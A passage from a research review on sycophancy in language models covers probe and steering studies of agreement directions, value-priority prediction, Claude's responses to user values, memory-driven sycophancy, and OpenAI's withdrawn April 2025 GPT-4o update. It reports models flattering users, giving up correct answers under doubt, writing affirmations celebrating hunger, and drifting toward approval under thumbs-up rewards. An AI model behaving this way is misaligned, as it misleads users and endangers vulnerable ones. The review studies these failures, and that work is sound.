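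Models also fail to use information when agreeing with the user isn't at issue. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the second figure is the share of hazards detected. Still, the gap is large, and sycophancy isn't needed to explain it.

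### Do different kinds of sycophancy share a direction?

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours on simple arithmetic and factual questions: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to a user's false claim with abandoning a neutral position to endorse a user's opinion. The table shows how similar the directions for these behaviours were.

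| Directions compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false and with true claims, early layers (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B | about 0.99 |
| The same pair at layer 25 | Qwen3-30B | about 0.07 |
| Either kind of agreement, and praise | Qwen3-30B | below 0.2 |
| Agreement on facts and on opinions (Baez and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 |
| Agreement on facts and on opinions | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 |
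| Agreement on facts and on opinions (Pandey) | Five open models | between −0.14 and 0.14 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues also changed each behaviour separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for agreement with false claims changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, but changed each of the other two by 1.0 point or less on average. Earlier researchers had still reduced "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction extracted from examples of mixed behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one, so steering along it shifts several at once.

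Agreement on facts and agreement on opinions seem to share a direction in some models but not in others. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual agreement detected opinion agreement almost as well as one trained on opinion agreement, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.93. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.92. Pandey found that the two kinds of agreement used overlapping attention heads but nearly unrelated directions in all five models tested. The results may differ partly because Pandey measured activity just before the reply and Baez and colleagues measured it at the end.

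Baez and colleagues reduced Llama's agreement with users' opinions to 7% by using separate directions for facts and opinions, compared with 14% for a combined direction. An intervention developed on factual questions might therefore do little for an assistant that echoes users' opinions.

### Predicting which value will win

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied value priorities in a similar way. They wrote requests that set two values against each other without naming them. In one, the user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café but has never been there. They kept the request the same and varied whether the system prompt put honesty or helpfulness first. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the outcome measure was the difference between the two scores.

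Che and Wu built their internal score in three steps:

1. For each pair of values, they fitted a direction that predicts the outcome from the model's activations.
2. They found the axis that these directions have most in common. Let $z$ be the activations' position on it.
3. They gave each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$, called its loading, so that the differences between loadings reproduce the fitted directions as closely as possible.

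In the simplest version, which uses a single shared axis, the score for value $i$ against value $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,z$$

and a higher score favours value $i$. Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.5 and helpfulness has −0.3. If $z$ is 2, the score is 1.6 and favours honesty. If $z$ is −2, it favours helpfulness. The loadings stay fixed, while $z$ varies with the prompt and the reply. Because each loading belongs to one value, the method can also predict a conflict that Che and Wu left out of the fitting, such as honesty against privacy.

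For conflicts left out of training in this way, the average AUROC was 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. These comparisons used only replies written under the same priority instruction, so detecting the instruction alone couldn't raise the score. When Che and Wu also trained on examples from the conflict itself, activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the reply would violate the stated priority with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier given only the text scored 0.68 to 0.70. The activations therefore contain some information about which value the reply will favor before the model starts writing it.

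The steering tests covered only layer 12 of Qwen2.5-7B. Across eight pairs of values, moving the activations from one end of the relevant direction to the other shifted the outcome by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

However, the direction may not be specific to the named values. When Che and Wu applied one pair's direction to another pair, it shifted the outcome by more than 10 points in 86% of cases. The shared axis also fitted conflicts involving helpfulness or user autonomy better than conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. The axis may mostly represent a choice between doing what the user asks and protecting someone. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) also supports caution about naming a direction after a value. The café owner's "honesty above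 comfort" is a different sort of conflict. The closest pair Che and Wu tested, honesty against long-term wellbeing, shifted by only 14.9 points even with its own direction, the least of any pair.

### Is the overruled request still there?

Che and Wu's score predicts the winning value, but it doesn't show that the model still represents a requested priority when the reply violates it. The best evidence that an overruled request can remain available comes from formatting rules. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting rules in the system prompt and the user message, such as bulleted lists in one and numbered lists in the other. Llama-3.1-8B almost always followed either kind of rule when it appeared alone, but in conflicts it followed the system prompt only about 10% of the time. Before the reply, a probe was 97% accurate at predicting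 which rule the model would follow, compared with 80% for a predictor that knew only the type of conflict, the wording style and where each rule appeared.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama toward the system prompt in four of these conflicts, which raised compliance from 13% to 53%. For list styles and opening greetings, the same direction worked whichever rule the system prompt contained. A general push toward bulleted lists would have failed when the system prompt asked for a different style, so the overruled instruction must still have been available inside the model. For JSON formatting and verb tense, steering worked with only one of the two rules in the system prompt, so a general push toward one format or tense might explain the result. No equivalent experiment has tested a user's value framework.

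Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, give some reason to expect a similar result for values. They compared the directions for values that models express by default with the directions for the same values when prompted. The two overlapped, but each had a distinct part. The part unique to prompted values also strengthened instruction-following in unrelated tasks, such as translation. A request for honesty may work partly by making the model follow instructions more generally, while its default trade-offs remain and compete with the request.

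### Is there a common mechanism?

No study has found a single internal mechanism behind both agreeing with users' opinions and keeping default priorities. Wang and colleagues did not test value priorities, and Che and Wu did not test user opinions. Some models have separate directions even for agreement on facts and agreement on opinions, which gives some reason to doubt that a single mechanism exists.

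Researchers could test this directly with the café plan. They would extract an agreement direction from conversations in which users state only opinions, then suppress it in conversations where the owner says only "I value honesty above comfort." If the frank reply became more common, the two behaviours would share some machinery. They would also need conversations with no stated value, because suppressing agreement might make the model blunter with everyone.

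Neither result would settle whether rewarding approval causes both behaviours. It could produce them through separate mechanisms, or they could share a mechanism that already existed after pretraining.

### What a direction can show about motive

A direction that predicts agreement does not show that the model seeks approval. Researchers choose the examples and the label, and the same direction could reflect a habit of repeating what users say or a tendency to treat their claims as evidence. It also might not influence the reply much. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user doubts it. Probes on one layer of Gemma-3-4B predicted this with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with directions from such probes gave erratic results. Steering a few attention heads worked better, and in Llama-3.2-3B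 it cut the rate of abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. Those heads attended strongly to the user's words of doubt, which a model could do whether or not it was seeking approval.

Jain and colleagues come closest to identifying a motive for sycophancy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to play three agreeable characters, motivated by warmth, approval or avoidance of conflict, and compared the resulting activations with those under a neutral prompt. The neutral activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding character's 85% of the time, although the neutral replies most often read like the approval-seeking character's. Jain and colleagues suggest that preference training leaves models conflict-avoidant by default. But the comparison included only three characters, all sycophantic, so one of them had to be the closest match. They also warn that the labels are for convenience and don't show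 that the model has human-like motives.

To show that a model is seeking approval, researchers would have to connect its agreement to a prediction about how someone will judge the reply. They could train two copies of an assistant on opposing documents about what raters reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and look for activity that differs with the expected reward. They could then patch that activity from the copy that expects raters to reward praise into the copy that expects them to reward frankness. If the second copy began to praise the café plan while still detecting the missing wages, that would be good evidence that it was acting on expected approval. If its agreement were only a habit, the patch should make little difference.

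## Deployed assistants, their users and developers' published rules

Most of the experiments so far used invented users. Real users rarely rank their values in one sentence, and the assistants they talk to also follow instructions from businesses and developers, so causes are harder to isolate. But developers publish rules about which of an assistant's priorities users may change, which makes the design explanation testable. If it is right, assistants should resist where the rules call for it and rarely elsewhere.

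### Values in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, examined how Claude responds to the values people express in conversation. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they used Claude models to label the values that users stated explicitly, such as "authenticity", and those that Claude expressed, openly or through its advice. The models also classified Claude's response to the user's values. Human reviewers found the value labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

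| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of conversations with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

The figures in the first column add up to 64.3%, the share of conversations in which the classifier found user values, although the paper presents them as if they covered only those conversations. The second column therefore divides each figure by 64.3%. When users expressed values, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time.

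Most of these values probably didn't conflict with Claude's defaults, so this is weaker evidence against general resistance than it looks. The values users stated most often were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, all of which were among the ten Claude expressed most often. Strong resistance occurred mainly when users valued things like "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often while seeking content that Anthropic's usage policy probably forbids. The design explanation fits that pattern well.

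The reframed conversations are closer to the café owner's case. They were disproportionately about mental health and relationships, and users often valued honesty or self-improvement while Claude expressed values such as "emotional validation". An assistant that comforted users who put "honesty above comfort" would produce the same pattern. However, the analysis links each value to reframing separately, so it doesn't show that Claude comforted the same users who valued honesty.

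Huang and colleagues also counted *mirroring*, where the same value label applies to both the user and Claude. Mirroring occurred in 20.1% of responses that supported the user's values, 15.3% of those that reframed them and 1.2% of those that strongly resisted them. They leave open whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

A mirrored value doesn't show that the user's priorities guided the advice. The labelling counted any endorsement of a user's value as a value Claude expressed, so "Since you value honesty" could count as mirroring even if Claude then praised the café plan. Some matches are also coincidences. Claude expressed "professionalism" in 22.9% of all the conversations and "clarity" in 16.6%, so a user who asked for a clear cover letter might have received one anyway. "Authenticity" came up most often in marketing copy, fiction and career materials, where it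 may describe the text the user wants rather than how they make decisions.

Measuring mirroring can also miss real influence. If Claude told the café owner to postpone the lease because the owner had asked for honesty, the response might be labelled "financial prudence" rather than "honesty". To measure influence, researchers would have to rerun the conversation with the user's value removed or reversed.

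Users often seem to leave their values unstated. The search for explicit statements found user values in only 45.1% of conversations, compared with 64.3% for the classifier. Unless one of the methods made many errors, in about a fifth of conversations Claude was responding to values that users had only implied. Models did badly when Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to infer values from past choices, so they may most often miss real users' priorities when users don't state them.

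### Advice from an assistant that knows the user

A long conversation history could help an assistant learn a user's priorities or give it more opportunities to please the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students replace their usual chatbot with one running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student sent an average of 90 queries. The researchers gave these histories to several models as context for new questions.

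The first set of questions came from ten Reddit conflicts in which readers had blamed the poster. The questions were rewritten so that any student could have asked them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a *memory profile*, a summary of the student that a model extracted from the history. The changes below are in percentage points.

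| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The prompt containing the memory profile also included an instruction to personalise the reply, which the researchers suggest may matter more than the information about the user. If so, some models responded to this instruction by taking the user's side. Some of the effect of the full histories doesn't come from information about the user, because unrelated conversations of the same length also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

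The students also rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini had described their personalities. These ratings had no significant relationship with how often the models cleared them of blame. This is only weak evidence that the models were not applying the students' own standards, because understanding a student better might make a model stricter with some and more lenient with others, and the average would hide both effects.

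The result was different for political explanations, where adding the student's history made no significant difference on average to how closely they reflected the student's views. The same two models explained a possible US policy on each of ten topics, such as taxes or immigration, with and without the history. Students rated each explanation's similarity to their own views from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). Adding the history did make a difference when the model understood the student's politics. Students rated this understanding from −2 to +2, and each extra point was associated with a similarity rating 0.20 higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT-4.1 Mini. Claude described the politics of 45% of students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

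The students supplied both ratings, and the regression doesn't adjust for how generously each student rated. Students who give high marks to everything would make understanding and mirroring look related even if the history had no effect. If the relationship is real, the models inferred students' positions and moved toward them, much as the models tested by Fu and colleagues did with group descriptions. That would show that models adapt to a student's opinions, but not that they would use the student's priorities to decide a new question.

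The two results suggest that agreement and perspective mirroring arise differently. Models cleared users of blame more often whether or not they understood the users, but reflected users' politics only when they understood them. The study is small, and GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant increase in agreement from either kind of personal context.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a deployed assistant becoming more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been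 keeping sycophancy in check.

The release was complete by Friday, 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Because the user had explicitly asked for them, the reply was also a failure to refuse a harmful request.

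Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response had been positive.

On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

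Because OpenAI restored the entire earlier model, the reversal is good evidence that the update caused the problem but doesn't show which change was responsible. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Memory is another, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory profiles also greatly increased agreement in three of the five models that Jain, Park and colleagues tested. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change.

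The most useful detail for the approval explanation is that test users liked a version that OpenAI soon withdrew for being too agreeable. Preference data had already suggested that raters often reward agreement, and users of a real product apparently did the same. But they were judging the whole update and may have liked its other improvements.

The episode provides almost no evidence about $v$, the reward for following a stated value. Users gave the thumbs ratings themselves, so someone who had asked for blunt feedback could have rewarded bluntness, and training on those ratings might have raised $v$ along with $a$. OpenAI could have checked by comparing the old and new versions among users who had asked for frankness in their saved instructions, but it mentions no such comparison in its accounts. In the first account, OpenAI promises users more control, including a choice of personalities,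 on the grounds that no single default suits everyone. It evidently distinguished letting users set the assistant's manner from letting the assistant flatter them.

### Results for newer models

GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. Its successors therefore scored lower, though the ranking doesn't show by how much.

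OpenAI has also published a broader test of whether its models follow its *Model Spec*, the public document describing how it wants them to behave. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the models' replies.

| Model | Replies that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
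| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures cover everything from safety to writing style, so a model could improve overall without becoming less sycophantic. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to measure a single behaviour well. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and some of the improvement arises because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, and it may have favoured answers like its own.

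More direct measurements show that models from the same developer can differ greatly. In experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggested answers far more often than Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic presumably trained both under the same constitution, so published principles don't determine how much weight a model gives to what users say.

### Which priorities users may change

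OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. OpenAI's later post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), explains which kinds of behaviour belong at which level.

| Level | What can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Avoiding help with catastrophic harm |
| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
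| Developer | The business building the product | An instruction to reply only in haiku |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user or the business | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or hints from context | Tone and style |

Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults, so users can in principle ask for flattery. They can also ask the assistant to roast them, and OpenAI generally wants it to comply, even though its default is to avoid abuse.

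These levels have fairly clear implications for the café. "I value honesty above comfort" mostly concerns tone and emphasis, which even a hint can change, so the assistant should open with the missing wages. "I value comfort above honesty" should make the reply gentler, but the assistant should still mention the wages, because the owner is describing herself or himself and not explicitly telling it to depart from the truth. "My plan is excellent" isn't an instruction and gives the assistant no reason to change its verdict. OpenAI therefore wants its models to follow users' value frameworks within limits and not to echo their opinions, which is the reverse of how sycophantic models behave.

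Anthropic's constitution leads to the same answer for the original request, since it lets users ask for blunt feedback. It is probably stricter about the reverse request, because it ranks honesty above helpfulness.

Neither company wants its assistant to aim for users' approval. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, published before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI already told the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. OpenAI has also committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In August 2026 it updated the Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The café owner's claim that the plan is excellent might be such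 a premise.

A published rule is evidence of what a developer intends, which may differ from what training produced. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as an example, because OpenAI's own Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps, including that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model that learned to be frank because frankness scored well on test questions about sycophancy might still flatter a café owner.

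Some resistance in deployed assistants may come from system prompts rather than training. System prompts take precedence over what users ask, and most providers keep them confidential. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that users may therefore mistake the effects of a system prompt for traits of the model. A café owner whose request for frankness has no effect might be using a product whose system prompt requires an encouraging tone. Providers can also change these prompts quickly. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, revised one of its prompts several times in a single week in July 2025, and OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem with a new system prompt rather than a new model.

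### Resistance that no rule requires

The design explanation works best for values that conflict with a developer's rules. Claude's strong resistance to users who valued rule-breaking is the clearest example. Claude-4-Sonnet was also difficult to prompt into rejecting benevolence, which may be another example but could have other causes.

Developers' published rules explain an assistant's resistance much less well when the user faces an everyday trade-off. Suppose someone is deciding whether to accept a promotion that would mean missing family dinners, and says that career matters more to them than family. OpenAI has no published rule that family should come first. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes OpenAI's aim as helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda. An assistant that kept advising this person to put family first would be resisting a priority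 that OpenAI had left to the user.

Existing experiments suggest that such resistance occurs, but they tested models these rules don't cover. RobotValues found it in small vision-language models making ordinary household choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that Llama and Gemini models were a poor match for users who prioritise achievement and status, though this may reflect only a strong default.

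A rule could also affect choices it was not meant to cover. According to its release notes, OpenAI added a root-level section in October 2025 about supporting people's connections to the wider world. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. A model trained on it might learn a broader preference for close relationships and apply that preference when giving advice about promotions. The resistance would then be an unintended effect of a deliberate rule. No published experiment has tested this.

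Researchers could separate intended from unintended resistance by testing one assistant on two pairs of opposing priorities, career against family and honesty against comfort. Users would state each priority once as a passing remark and once as an explicit instruction, and the researchers would measure, in log-odds, how far the advice moved from its default. If OpenAI's models behaved as the Spec intends, explicit wording would matter most when a user put comfort above honesty. The assistant would follow "career above family" about as readily as "family above career", because no rule protects either. A large difference between those two would need another explanation, such as raters' preferences or the model's training text.

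The researchers would also have to know everything in the system prompt. That is difficult with a commercial model, because OpenAI can insert system messages that even the businesses building on its models don't see. An open model such as gpt-oss-120b, which researchers can run on their own computers, would avoid that problem.
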